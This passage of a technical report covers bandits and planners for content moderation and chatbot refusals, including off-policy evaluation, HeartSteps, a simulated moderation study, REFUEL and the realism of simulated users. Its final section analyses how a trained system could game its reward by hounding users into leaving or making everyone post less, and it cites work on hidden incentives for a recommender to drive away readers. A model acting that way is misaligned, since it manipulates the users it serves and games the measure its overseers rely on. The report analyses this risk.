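That calculation changes only the first reply and assumes that the system treats returning users as before. To evaluate a policy for whole conversations, the company has to multiply the ratios from every turn:

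$$\prod_{t=1}^{H} \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{p_t}$$

where $H$ is the number of turns and $s_t$ the state of the conversation. Suppose the old policy chose between refusing and redirecting with a coin flip at each of ten turns, and the new policy always redirects. Each redirect has a ratio of 1/0.5, or 2, so a conversation with ten redirects has a weight of $2^{10}$, or 1,024. A conversation with even one refusal has a weight of zero. In a log of 100,000 conversations, only about 98 would count, and a few unusual users among them could swing the result. At twenty turns, the company would be lucky to find a single usable conversation.

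Under some assumptions, the variance of such estimates grows at least exponentially with the number of steps, according to *Low Variance Off-policy Evaluation with State-based Importance Sampling* (2022). To reduce the variance, an analyst can weight the score at each turn by only the ratios up to that turn, since later replies can't affect earlier scores. In the coin-flip example, the score at turn three would have a weight of 8, and one conversation in eight would count towards it. But Liu, Bacon and Brunskill (2019) showed in *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* that this doesn't always reduce the variance. It helps a great deal under certain conditions, which the analyst would have to check for their data.

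Logs are far more useful for estimating the effect of changing one decision than for evaluating a long plan. That is a good reason to keep using a bandit and try to correct its focus on immediate results.

### Measuring the reward for longer

The simplest fix is to wait before scoring an action. In the chatbot example, a bandit that counted the user's return visit as part of the reward would compare 0 with 0.6 and choose correctly without any planning.

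Meta has used a bandit of this kind against scraping, the automated copying of data from its sites. *Predictive Response Optimization* (Wilson, Goh and colleagues, 2025) describes how the system chooses among actions such as showing a warning, requiring a code sent by text message, logging the account out or disabling it. For each action, the system predicts how much scraping the account will do over a fixed period afterwards, how many days it will be active and whether its owner will report a bug. The inputs include earlier actions against the account, so the system can learn that a second warning works less well than a first. It doesn't model how an action changes the account's later state.

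Randomized tests in 2023 compared the bandit with hand-written rules on accounts that Meta's classifiers had flagged as automated. On Instagram, with about 546,000 accounts in each group, the bandit reduced scraping by 59% without making accounts less active. On Facebook the reduction was only 4.5%. Wilson and colleagues explain that Instagram's existing rule was crude, disabling any account above a threshold, and that they had spent more time tuning the Instagram system. The tests show that a bandit can beat simple rules, but they don't compare it with a system that plans ahead.

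The scrapers also adapted to the system. When Meta added a warning that users had to acknowledge before continuing, the bandit chose it 13% of the time. A month later that share had fallen to 4%, because some scrapers had learned to get past the warning and carried on almost immediately. The system retrained daily and kept trying different actions, so it moved away from the warning without manual intervention. But it could not have predicted that using the warning heavily would teach scrapers to defeat it.

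Measuring rewards over a longer period delays the results. With a 28-day reward, the newest complete result is four weeks old, and Instagram's scrapers had adapted in about that time. Platforms can sometimes use an earlier sign instead, such as whether the user rewords the request within an hour, if they have checked that it predicts what happens later.

The other drawback is that the total depends on how the system treats the same person later in the period. Suppose the chatbot becomes much better at handling reworded requests, and the penalty for a return falls from 2 to 0.2. Refusing is now worth 0.9 and redirecting 0.78, so refusing is the better choice again. A planner could calculate this as soon as it was given the new penalty. The bandit could learn it only after enough refused users had come back and used the improved system.

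### The cost of one more message

The health app HeartSteps sends people suggestions to get up and walk. A suggestion may help in the next half hour, but it can also become annoying and make later suggestions less effective. Moderators face the same problem if users start ignoring warnings. On Twitter, people canceled a smaller share of their flagged replies each time they saw the prompt.

Liao, Greenewald and colleagues (2019), in *Personalized HeartSteps*, designed the algorithm for a 90-day trial with people who had mildly raised blood pressure. Five times a day, it decides whether to send a suggestion, and its immediate reward depends on the person's steps over the next 30 minutes. To keep track of the burden, it calculates a "dosage":

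$$X_{t+1} = 0.95\,X_t + \begin{cases}1 & \text{if the app sent a suggestion since the last decision}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

A suggestion's contribution to the dosage halves in a little under three days. Someone who gets a suggestion at every opportunity ends up with a dosage close to 20.

Adding the dosage to the context lets a bandit learn that a tired user responds less. But it would still send a suggestion whenever the immediate benefit was positive, even if waiting would make tomorrow's suggestions more effective. Liao and colleagues therefore added an estimated delayed cost. The algorithm favors sending when

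$$f(s)^{\top}\beta > \eta(x)$$

The left side is the estimated immediate benefit in situation $s$, and $\eta(x)$ is the estimated loss of future benefit at dosage $x$. If $\eta$ is zero, the algorithm is an ordinary bandit.

The algorithm's estimate of the benefit is uncertain, so it uses Thompson sampling, which chooses each action with a probability equal to the estimated chance that the action is best. If the estimated benefit is 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.05, the probability that sending is worthwhile is about 98% with no delayed harm, but about 34% with a delayed harm of 0.12.

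To estimate $\eta$, the algorithm uses a very simple Markov decision process in which only the dosage carries over from one decision to the next. It treats everything else, including the weather and the person's location, as drawn independently each time. This is certainly wrong in detail, since someone at work now will probably still be there in two hours. But it leaves the algorithm very little to learn about the future, which matters when each person provides data from only five decisions a day.

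Liao and colleagues tested the algorithm on simulated participants based on an earlier trial, in which 37 people had received suggestions at random for six weeks. It earned a higher total reward than an ordinary bandit for 29 of the 37. But it was also better protected against errors in its model of how much people walk without a suggestion, so accounting for the delayed negative effects of suggestions may not explain all of the improvement.

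The way they tuned the algorithm is more direct evidence. They tried six values for the discount factor $\gamma$, which sets how much a future reward counts compared with an immediate one. One of the values was zero, which would have removed the delayed penalty, but 0.9 did best in all three rounds of tuning. According to *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (Gazi, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a discount factor works roughly like planning $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps ahead, which here means ten decisions, or two days. The result still depends on how well a small trial captured the effect of dosage.

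Early data from eight real participants showed two problems with the algorithm. One person's response to the suggestions began to decline around July 10, but the algorithm didn't start sending fewer until July 16. Another person wasn't responding at all, yet the app still sent suggestions 20% to 40% of the time. Liao and colleagues were revising the algorithm to address both.

Some of those unhelpful messages were deliberate. The algorithm always keeps the chance of sending between 10% and 80%, partly to keep learning and partly so researchers can reweight the data afterwards. In the example above, it would cut the 98% to 80%. Reweighting lets researchers evaluate single decisions but not whole histories, because the ratios for each decision multiply. A 90-day trial has 450 decision times, so a ratio of just 1.1 at each would produce a weight of about four billion billion.

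A cruder method subtracts a penalty of a fixed form from the reward. Oralytics, an app that reminds people to brush their teeth, scores each reminder by the quality of brushing minus such a penalty. *Replicable Bandits for Digital Health Interventions* (2024) calls the penalty a "crude approximation" of delayed effects. *Reward Design For An Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care* (2022) explains that the developers chose its size by simulation, looking at results for the worst-off users as well as the average. A platform could do the same for warnings, but it would first need a trial to measure how much each extra warning weakens the next.

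### Six moderators on a simulated platform

In *Control-Theoretic Content Moderation*, Tessa and colleagues took planning much further. They simulated a platform with 10,000 users for 100 time steps and repeated each simulation ten times. Each post had a harmfulness score from 0 to 1, and a moderator chose one of five actions for it.

| Action | Harmfulness it suits | Effect on the post's impact | Author's later harmfulness | Author's later activity |
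|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0–0.2 | None | No change | No change |
| Warning | 0.2–0.4 | None | −10% | No change |
| Demotion | 0.4–0.6 | −75% | No change | No change |
| Removal | 0.6–0.8 | −100% | −20% | −20% |
| Ban | 0.8–1.0 | −100% | No change | −100% |

The researchers scored each moderator by its total loss. Harmfulness, activity and engagement each add the square of the percentage gap between the platform's level and a target, so activity 20% below its target adds 0.04. The targets for activity and engagement are their levels without moderation, while the target for harmfulness is well below that level. Actions that are too harsh or too mild for the post add a further penalty.

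Tessa and colleagues compared six moderators under ordinary conditions and during a surge, when users temporarily became more inclined to post harmful content.

| Moderator | How it chooses | Loss, ordinary | Loss, surge |
|---|---|---|---|
| No moderation | Never acts | 0.621 | 1.565 |
| Fixed removal | Removes posts that score above 0.7 | 0.677 | 1.298 |
| Adaptive removal | Lowers the removal threshold when the platform is too harmful | 0.625 | 1.310 |
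| Severity-based rule | Picks the action that suits the post's harmfulness | 0.315 | 1.241 |
| Predictive control | Picks the action with the best predicted effect on all the targets | 0.080 | 0.912 |
| Feedback control | Uses the same predictions, but corrects more strongly the further the platform has been from its targets | 0.065 | 0.661 |

Under ordinary conditions, fixed removal of the worst posts was worse than doing nothing. It met the target for harmfulness, but each removal permanently reduced how much the author posted. Its activity loss of 0.340 corresponds to a typical shortfall in activity of about 58%, compared with about 16% for feedback control, which tolerated slightly more harm.

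Much of the improvement came from having milder actions available. The severity-based rule does not plan ahead or take the state of the platform into account, yet under ordinary conditions it achieved more than half of feedback control's improvement over fixed removal. In the surge it achieved less than a tenth, because it issued many bans in response to the extra harmful posts. Even feedback control performed poorly in the surge, with activity typically about 55% below its target.

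### What happens without lookahead

The simulation doesn't include a bandit. The closest equivalent is in an appendix, where Tessa and colleagues set the planners' lookahead to zero, so predictions of an action's lasting effects no longer influence the choice.

Without lookahead, predictive control banned many users early on, and its loss was substantially higher. As the table of actions shows, a ban and a removal have the same immediate effect on a post, so for a moderator that ignores the future, the only disadvantage of a ban is the penalty for harshness. The bandit makes the same mistake when it refuses because it can't account for who will return. With a lookahead of 50 steps, the bans largely disappeared, and a lookahead of 15 steps was enough for most of the improvement.

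Removing the lookahead from feedback control made no statistically significant difference, though a modest effect could have gone unnoticed in only ten simulations. Still, the moderator with the lowest loss apparently didn't need to predict the future, because it kept measuring how far the platform was from its targets and adjusting. A bandit could use the same information if its context included the platform's recent state and its reward covered activity as well as harm. The result therefore supports planning less strongly than the main table suggests.

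### Testing the assumptions

The planners also had several advantages they wouldn't have on a real platform. Tessa and colleagues assume that interventions have permanent effects, but they based the 10% effect of a warning on *Short of Suspension*, where the drop in hateful language was temporary. If a time step is a day, a warning that works for 50 steps prevents about seven times as much harm as one that works for a week.

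The same assumption leads a planner to overestimate the harm of removals. If a removal permanently cuts an author's activity by 20%, the loss over a 50-day lookahead is ten days' worth of posts. If the author recovers after a week, the loss is only 1.4 days' worth. On Facebook, the drop in commenting after a deletion may well have faded within a month. A planner that treated the drop as permanent could avoid removals that would have done more good than harm.

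The effects also don't weaken with repetition. If each warning cuts an author's remaining harmfulness by 10%, ten warnings remove about 65% of the original amount. The simulated planners therefore had little reason to use warnings sparingly, although real users are more likely to tune out by the tenth one.

Individual reactions vary in the simulation, and an intervention occasionally backfires. But an appendix states that the planners have access to the probability distributions that produce those reactions, including the true averages. Researchers are struggling to measure these numbers on real platforms. *Control-Theoretic Content Moderation* outlines how a planner could learn the effects as it runs, but the experiments don't include this. It would be useful to test a planner whose model doubles the true effect of warnings, or gets the size right but treats the effect as permanent. Errors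 in predicted reactions can also build up from step to step, which is a serious problem when developers train chatbots on simulated conversations.

The simulated users can't reword a post to lower its score, leave because they are annoyed, or copy each other's tricks, and the moderators know exactly how harmful each post is. The planners also have an advantage because they are scored on the quantity they try to minimize, while fixed removal was never designed to preserve activity. The simulation is good evidence that choosing moderation rules without considering their side effects can do damage, but it can't show how much a real platform would gain by planning.

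### When a bandit is enough

A bandit is enough when its reward captures everything that matters about the user's reaction, for example when the reaction ends quickly. If a warning changes what people write for a week and then wears off, a reward measured over that week will include nearly all of the effect.

Gazi and colleagues note that the bandit assumption often suits experiments in which each decision concerns a new person, but is unlikely to suit repeated decisions about the same person. It may therefore suit a chatbot on a shop's website if most visitors use it only once. Even then, new users can try a workaround that earlier users posted on a forum, so the platform should check whether the mix of messages changes after it changes its policy.

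Silent interventions are a third case. Hiding comments on Facebook had no measurable effect on what their authors did next, so there was no author reaction to plan for. The bandit can weigh the harm that hiding prevents against the downside of hiding harmless comments.

Planning is more useful when a platform deals with the same people repeatedly and the effects of its actions accumulate or weaken with repetition. A third warning may work only if the first two weren't used for trivial offenses. A ban can deprive a platform of years of harmless posts, a loss that no practical reward period would cover. *A Map of Bandits for E-commerce* (2021) suggests that a bandit can still be a good starting point when long-term effects are significant, even if it isn't the best final choice.

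Allowing for a delayed negative effect when there is none doesn't have to reduce performance much. *Active Measuring in Reinforcement Learning With Delayed Negative Effects* (2025) tested this in 42 simulated environments based on HeartSteps participants. Its algorithm had to learn whether taking an extra measurement from a user had a delayed negative effect. When there was none, an algorithm that always took the measurement did best, but the learning algorithm did almost as well.

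A platform can find out whether it needs to plan before it builds a planner. In the chatbot example, counting the return changes the decision because refusing brings back 40 percentage points more users than redirecting, at a cost of 2 each:

$$(0.5 - 0.1) \times 2 = 0.8 > 0.2$$

The 0.2 on the right is the refusal's immediate advantage. A company could estimate both sides by randomly assigning the first reply and following users for a few weeks. If the left side were 0.05, the bandit's choice would still be the better one.

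## Training chatbots on past conversations or on simulated users

A developer who wants a chatbot to account for what users do after a refusal needs conversations to train it on. Past conversations contain real people's reactions to an older chatbot. Simulated users can react to the new one but may not react as people would.

### Improving one reply at a time

Developers often train chatbots on preferences between replies. They take a logged conversation, cut it off after one of the user's messages, and collect two possible replies to that message. A person or a reward model picks the better one. A common method called direct preference optimization (DPO) then adjusts the chatbot to increase

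$$\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

Here $x$ is the conversation so far, $y^+$ is the better reply and $y^-$ is the worse one. $\pi$ is the probability that the chatbot gives a reply, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same probability before training. The function $\sigma$ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ controls how sharply training responds to each preference. The formula rewards the chatbot for becoming more likely to give the better reply and less likely to give the worse one.

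Training changes the reply but not the conversation history $x$. Another model generated the chatbot's side of that history, so the user was responding to that model. The method is therefore a contextual bandit that treats each history as a separate case.

### When the refusal changes

In an invented log, a user asks how to get into an email account. The old chatbot answers, "I can't help with that," and the user writes, "Why not? It's my own account." The developer now wants a chatbot that explains the official recovery process but leaves out anything a thief could use. A user who got that reply might say thanks, ask for the missing part or leave, but probably wouldn't write "Why not?" If the developer uses this log to train the new chatbot's second reply, the chatbot is trained to respond to a complaint about a refusal that it no longer gives.

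Pasting the new reply into the old conversation doesn't help, because "Why not?" would then follow a reply that never said no.

Suppose the log contains 1,000 such requests, of which the old chatbot refused 950 and partly answered 50. If the new chatbot partly answers 95% of the time, only 50 of the logged histories resemble those it will usually face. Propensity reweighting can give those 50 more influence, but it can't help if the old chatbot always refused, because the log would then contain no histories with partial answers.

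### Practicing on its own conversations

*Regressing the Relative Future* (Gao, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) describes this mismatch as "covariate shift". Its remedy, REFUEL, trains the chatbot on conversations it has held itself.

The chatbot first talks with a simulated user for up to five turns. The software then goes back to a random turn, has the chatbot write a different reply, and lets the conversation run to the end again. A reward model scores both complete conversations, and training adjusts the chatbot so that

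$$\ln\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid s)} - \ln\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y' \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y' \mid s)} \approx \eta\,(r - r')$$

where $s$ is the shared history, $y$ and $y'$ are the two replies, $r$ and $r'$ are the scores of the conversations they led to, and $\eta$ sets the size of the adjustment. If $\eta$ is 1 and the conversation after $y$ scores 0.7 higher, the odds of choosing $y$ over $y'$ double. A reply therefore gets credit for what it leads to. The updated chatbot then holds new conversations, so the histories keep up with its behavior.

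REFUEL makes two changes, using fresh histories and counting later turns. Gao and colleagues tested versions with only one of these changes, all starting from the same small model, Llama-3-8B. They used GPT-4 to judge how often each version beat the original model on 500 prompts.

| What training improves | Source of the histories | Average win rate, turns 1–5 | Win rate at turn 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
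| Last reply only | Existing dataset | 51.5% | 48.4% |
| Last reply only | Its own conversations | 54.2% | 57.8% |
| Any reply, scored on the whole conversation | Existing dataset | 54.2% | 54.6% |
| Any reply, scored on the whole conversation (REFUEL) | Its own conversations | 56.6% | 58.6% |

On average, each change adds about 2.7 points and the two together add about 5. By the fifth turn, fresh histories alone add 9.4 points, which chance would not easily produce with 500 prompts. One would expect this if old histories become less relevant as a conversation goes on.

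However, the same model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the user in both training and testing. In a second experiment, Gao and colleagues took the user's questions from existing datasets and did not change them in response to the chatbot's replies. REFUEL again performed best. Using fixed questions is reasonable when a user is working through homework problems, but not when the chatbot has just refused the user's request.

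### How far small differences can add up

*From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much the mismatch could matter. It starts with the deviation $\varepsilon_i$, which measures how differently two chatbots reply at turn $i$. To compute it, add up the absolute differences in the probability of each possible reply, then average over the old chatbot's conversation histories. For example, if the old chatbot always refuses 80% of the time and redirects 20%, and the new one always refuses 77.5% and redirects 22.5%, the deviation is 0.025 + 0.025, or 0.05.

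Over a conversation of $H$ turns, the two chatbots' expected total rewards can differ by at most

$$R_{\max}\left[H\varepsilon_1 + (H-1)\varepsilon_2 + \dots + 2\varepsilon_{H-1} + \varepsilon_H\right]$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward or penalty in one turn. The formula multiplies each deviation by the number of turns remaining, including the current one. Early deviations count for more because they can change every later history.

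With a deviation of 0.05 at each of ten turns and a maximum reward of 1, the limit is

$$0.05 \times (10 + 9 + \dots + 1) = 0.05 \times 55 = 2.75$$

For a single turn, it is 0.05. Twenty turns give 10.5, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the limit.

This is an upper limit. Reaching it would require every small deviation to permanently change the course of the conversation, but real users may not react to a slightly different reply at all. The formula limits differences in either direction, so the new chatbot may also be better than the old one. The theorem shows only that errors compound no faster than quadratically, though Wang and colleagues write that it establishes that they do compound quadratically.

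The limit is also least useful when a developer makes a big change. If rewards range from −1 to 1, two chatbots' totals over ten turns can't differ by more than 20. Once the deviation passes 0.36, the limit is above 20, so it adds no information. Going from 95% refusals to 5% is a deviation of 1.8. If every wording counts as a separate reply, even two chatbots that refuse equally often could be close to the maximum deviation of 2.

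The quadratic growth also depends on the chatbot earning rewards at every turn. If the only reward comes at the end, the same proof gives a limit of 10 × 0.05, or 0.5. Wang and colleagues used end-of-conversation rewards in their experiments.

The same formula applies to errors in a simulated user, but $\varepsilon_i$ is now the difference between the real and simulated users' next messages. Suppose 10% of real users would leave at each turn and the simulated user never does. That alone is an error of 0.2 per turn (0.1 too few departures plus 0.1 too many continuations), which gives a limit of 11 over ten turns. The formula doesn't show whether a log or a simulator would be worse in practice.

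### Tutoring and editing

Wang and colleagues trained a small model, Gemma-3-4B, on two tasks. In one, it tutored a simulated student through hard math problems and was scored on the accuracy of the final answer. In the other, it edited a document for a user who gave vague instructions and was scored with BLEU, which measures how closely the wording matches a target text on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Training | Tutoring accuracy (%) | Editing score (BLEU) |
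|---|---|---|
| None | 82.3 | 32.2 |
| Logged conversations | 85.0 | 33.8 |
| Untuned simulator | 89.3 | 26.1 |
| Tuned simulator | 91.5 | 34.6 |

On tutoring, training with either simulator gave better results than training on the log. On editing, training with the untuned simulator gave much worse results than training on the log, and left the model worse than it was before training. The tuned simulator gave a score 0.8 higher than the log on editing, but this difference is smaller than the variation between repeated runs and could be noise. The difference between the two simulators on tutoring could also be noise.

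Wang and colleagues explain that untuned simulators tend to accept bad answers or give away the right one. The simulator could see the target document, so the chatbot may have learned to rely on hints that a different user wouldn't give.

The biggest weakness is that no people took part. The paper describes the tuned simulator as aligned with human behavior, but according to an appendix, the researchers tuned it on conversations in which a larger model, Qwen3-235B, played the user. Their "logged conversations" came from the same source. Qwen3-235B also played the user in the final tests and judged the tutoring answers. The tuned simulator had therefore learned to imitate the test user. Its advantage shows that it helps to train with a simulator that resembles the test user, but the tests don't show whether the tuned simulator would help with real users.

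Both tasks also differ from moderation. A student who wants the right answer and a tutor who wants to provide it have the same goal, but a user who wants something the chatbot should withhold may lie about the reason, lose their temper or try another chatbot.

### Learning from what users type next

Meta's researchers tried to learn more from real conversations by treating the user's next message as feedback. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* gives the following breakdown of user messages in WildChat's ChatGPT conversations.

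| Type of message | Share of all user messages |
|---|---|
| First request in a conversation | 27.1% |
| New request | 40.4% |
| Another attempt, with feedback | 26.5% |
| Another attempt, without feedback | 4.8% |
| Praise | 1.3% |

Over a third of users' messages after the first one contain a hint about what was wrong with the previous reply. If a user writes "Add some numbers," a model rewrites the earlier reply with numbers in it. Direct preference optimization (DPO) then trains the chatbot to favor the rewrite over the original.

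The trained model's replies beat ChatGPT's original ones 52.0% of the time, as scored by a judge model, up from 32.5% before training. But a version that rewrote the replies without the feedback reached 46.3%, so most of the improvement didn't depend on what users had said. The feedback was also noisy. In a separate comparison, the method gained 23.4 points when the researchers filtered out poor rewrites, but only 2.5 when they didn't.

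Refusals are difficult for this method. Kireyev found that most people who kept chatting after a refusal repeated the request or pressed for an answer. A rewrite that gives them what they asked for would satisfy the feedback but undo the refusal, unless the filter catches the rewrite.

The data also has the same mismatch as the email example. To avoid training on ChatGPT's text, the researchers kept the users' messages and had Llama-3.1-8B write new replies. A user who complained about ChatGPT's answer now appears to be complaining about Llama's. The researchers gave Llama the surrounding conversation, which may have made its replies fit better, but nobody knows what the user would have said in response to them.

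People who leave after a refusal give no feedback, so the method can't learn from their reaction. The researchers developed a second method for requests without a follow-up. It summarizes the user's preferences from their other conversations, generates 64 replies and has a reward model choose the best and worst for that user. This method uses the request but not the fact that the user left. The researchers also kept only users with enough history and meaningful feedback, which excludes many people who gave up early.

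### Whether simulated users push back like real ones

A simulator could fill that gap if it reacted as people do. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) tested this on WildChat conversations in which the chatbot had clearly challenged or agreed with something the user believed. Simulators wrote the user's next message based on the conversation up to that point. A language model then judged whether each real or simulated message pushed back. The pushback rates among those who replied were as follows:

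| Who wrote the next message | After a challenge | After agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Real users | 20.5% | 8.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 27.1% | 27.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 33.8% | 25.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 50.0% | 33.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43.4% | 23.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.5% | 7.1% |

(The Claude models wrote messages for only about 200 of the 1,800 or so conversations, but real users pushed back at similar rates in that subset.)

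GPT-6 Luna pushed back as often when the chatbot agreed with the user as when it challenged them. A developer who tested a warning on it would conclude that warnings don't increase resistance. Sonnet and Opus responded differently to challenge and agreement, but argued far too much overall. A simulator can therefore be right about how much people argue and wrong about what makes them argue, or the reverse.

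The Luna result depends partly on what counts as pushback. After a challenge, Luna often wrote messages beginning "I meant ...", and about half of those Huang had checked insisted on the original request in other words. If all the "I meant" messages count as pushback, Luna's rates become 48.3% and 30.5%, compared with 26.2% and 11.1% for real users. Luna's rate then changes about as much after a challenge as real users' does, but its baseline is much higher.

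Under every definition, Luna responded mostly to whether the chatbot was right. It pushed back against 21% of the challenges that a judge model considered correct and 49% of the incorrect ones, compared with 19% and 24% for real users. In one conversation, the chatbot agreed with a user's mistaken claim about black holes, and Luna, playing that user, corrected the claim. For moderation, this suggests that such a simulator would predict reactions to justified refusals fairly well but exaggerate reactions to unjustified ones. Showing Luna examples of real users' replies brought its overall rate of pushback closer to theirs, but Luna still didn't push back more after challenges.

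### Anger and leaving

Simulated customers also seem too polite. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), Zhou, Sun and colleagues had 451 people and 31 simulators bring the same 165 customer-service tasks to the same AI agent. GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its messages, compared with 15% for people. When things went wrong, people were more likely to blame the agent, while simulators tended to suggest another approach. The agent completed 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulators, which suggests the simulators were easier to serve.

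Zhou and colleagues measured anger by applying word lists to whole conversations, so their results don't show how people react to a particular failure. Their participants were also paid to play customers. Someone who had actually lost a plane ticket would presumably be angrier, so the true gap may be larger.

*ConvApparel* (2026) offers a more direct way to test simulated frustration. Its 897 paid participants shopped for clothes with either a good assistant or a deliberately bad one, and reported more frustration with the bad one. A realistic simulator should show a similar increase.

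Developers can also program simulated users to get angry. In *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* (2025), the chance of an angry message rises with each failure, and once the user is angry, they stay cynical until the conversation ends. This helps developers check whether an agent can cope with angry customers. But the rule cannot simulate someone like the man who was angry when ChatGPT told him to seek help and later decided it had been right.

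Other work has made simulated users sound more human. *TRACER* (2026) trained a simulator to produce more of the typos, fillers and unfinished sentences that real people write. Judges found it much more convincing than simulators based on Gemini and Doubao models, but writing like a real person doesn't ensure that a simulated user will quit when a real person would.

*Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) examines whether a simulator reproduces customers' loss of interest, using 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, 793 of whom paid. At several points in a sample of these conversations, the simulator wrote the customer's next message, and a language model classified both that message and the real one. Among customers who never bought anything, it classified 25.1% of the real messages as resistant, but only 13.5% of the simulated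 ones. For example, the simulator wrote "How much?" at a point where the real customer had written "Busy."

Chen then told the simulator that it could act uninterested or impatient. This made it more realistic when simulating non-buyers but too resistant when simulating buyers, and Chen concludes that the instruction only moved the error from one group to the other.

That conclusion doesn't follow, because even a perfect simulator would show this pattern. Suppose that after identical conversations, half of the customers write "Busy" and never buy, while the other half ask the price and do buy. A perfect simulator can't predict which customers will buy, so it writes "Busy" half the time for both groups, which is less often than the real non-buyers and more often than the real buyers. With the instruction, the simulator's average interest was off by only 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 4, so the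 instruction may have worked quite well.

The same problem exaggerates the gap for non-buyers. Combining buyers and non-buyers gives a fairer comparison, with resistance in roughly 20% of real messages and 14% of simulated ones. The simulator was still too cooperative, but by a smaller margin. Every comparison used a point where the real customer had written something, so the study can't measure how often people leave without replying.

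### Tuning a simulator on real conversations

In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested whether simulators reproduce silent departures. They replayed real conversations and let each simulator decide at every turn whether to continue. Models told to play a user almost never ended the conversation. A model tuned on what WildChat users had written usually recognized where the real person had stopped.

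In another test, 283 people compared copies of one small model, each trained with a different simulator, on writing tasks. They preferred the copy trained with a role-playing simulator to the original model in 50.6% of comparisons, which is no detectable improvement. The copy trained with the tuned simulator won 58.1%.

This is much better evidence for tuning than the tutoring experiment, because real people both supplied the tuning data and judged the results. But participants had to complete at least five turns, so the evaluation didn't penalize a chatbot that would otherwise have made them quit sooner.

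Suh and colleagues also trained a copy on logged conversations, one reply at a time. On WildBench, a set of real requests, it beat all the copies trained with role-playing simulators and tied with the one trained with the tuned simulator. WildBench favors log training because it also tests single replies to a fixed history. In full conversations with five simulators, the copy trained with the tuned simulator scored 0.9 to 2.2 points out of 100 higher than the log-trained copy. The human participants didn't try the log-trained copy, so nobody knows whether people would prefer it to the copy trained with the tuned simulator.

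A simulator tuned on a static dataset has the same gaps as the data. If the logged chatbot always refused flatly, the data contains no reactions to partial answers, and the simulator has to extrapolate. Suh and colleagues warn that a simulator must stay realistic as the chatbot's behavior changes during training. They suggest retraining the simulator along the way, or starting from real conversations and simulating only a few turns. Short simulations are safer because the limit in Wang and colleagues' formula grows quickly with length. With an error of 0.05 per turn, it is 0.3 for three turns and 2.75 for ten.

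Before using a simulator to choose between refusals, a company could check it against a randomized trial with real users. The simulator would have to predict the difference between users' reactions to a flat refusal and to a partial answer. A simulator that correctly predicts how many users leave overall, but predicts the same rate after both replies, can't help the company choose.

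## When training rewards a change in the user

Even with a simulator that predicted people's reactions perfectly, a developer would still have to decide which reactions to reward. Users may post harmful content less often because they have become more considerate, because they have become afraid to post, or because they have left. The main objection to sequential training is that a system may produce whichever of these changes is easiest. It could drive away people who complain about moderation, or discourage everyone from posting lawful opinions.

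### Two rewards for one forum

An invented forum has 100 users. Twenty of them argue a lot, often with the moderators, and each posts 10 harmful and 40 harmless messages a month. The other 80 each post 1 harmful message and 20 harmless ones. Apart from doing nothing, a system in training could arrive at any of three policies:

- Warnings cut everyone's harmful messages by 30%.
- Hounding the 20 arguers, by deleting their borderline posts and ignoring their appeals, makes 15 of them leave.
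- Unpredictable deletions make everyone so wary that they post half as much of everything.

The platform could score these by the total number of harmful messages, or by the number per remaining user plus a penalty of 0.1 for each departure. A lower score is better in both cases.

| Policy | Users left | Harmless messages | Total harmful messages | Harmful per remaining user, plus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
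| Nothing | 100 | 2,400 | 280 | 2.80 |
| Warnings | 100 | 2,400 | 196 | 1.96 |
| Hounding | 85 | 1,800 | 130 | 3.03 |
| Unpredictable deletions | 100 | 1,200 | 140 | 1.40 |

Hounding scores best on the total. Dividing by the number of remaining users doesn't fix this on its own, because the people who left had posted the most harm (the survivorship effect from Reddit's bans). Without the penalty, hounding would score 1.53 and still beat warnings. The penalty makes hounding score worse than doing nothing. With the penalty, driving someone out of an otherwise unmoderated forum improves the score only if they post at least 13 harmful messages a month, so the system could still remove a serious harasser.

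But the penalized score is highest for unpredictable deletions, because people write half as much and so break half as many rules, and nobody leaves. Neither reward gives the highest score to warnings, the only policy that reduces harmful messages without losing any harmless ones.

Real interventions can also make people write less, as Facebook's deletions did in the first week. A reward based only on harmful messages would give the system full credit for any reduction that came from people writing less.

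### Learning, steering and hidden incentives

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner separate two ways for a model to do well when its predictions affect people. If a platform replaces model $\phi$ with model $\theta$, the new model's performative risk is

$$PR(\theta) = \underbrace{\text{Risk}(\theta, \mathcal{D}(\phi))}_{\text{learning}} + \underbrace{\text{Risk}(\theta, \mathcal{D}(\theta)) - \text{Risk}(\theta, \mathcal{D}(\phi))}_{\text{steering}}$$

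Learning means fitting the data that people already produce, and steering means getting them to produce different data. The invented filter that deters people settled at a strictness of 0.333 after retraining. Moving it to the performative optimum of 0.429 raises the loss on existing messages from 0.278 to 0.282, but people then post fewer harmful messages, which lowers the loss to 0.271. The whole improvement comes from steering, and the formula has no term for how the filter got people to post fewer harmful messages.

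Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, studied when a system will learn to influence its users. A news recommender scored on how accurately it predicts clicks, for example, would do better if its least predictable readers left. An algorithm that optimizes only immediate reward doesn't learn from this later benefit, so the incentive stays hidden. The worry is that a seemingly harmless change to the training could reveal it to the algorithm.

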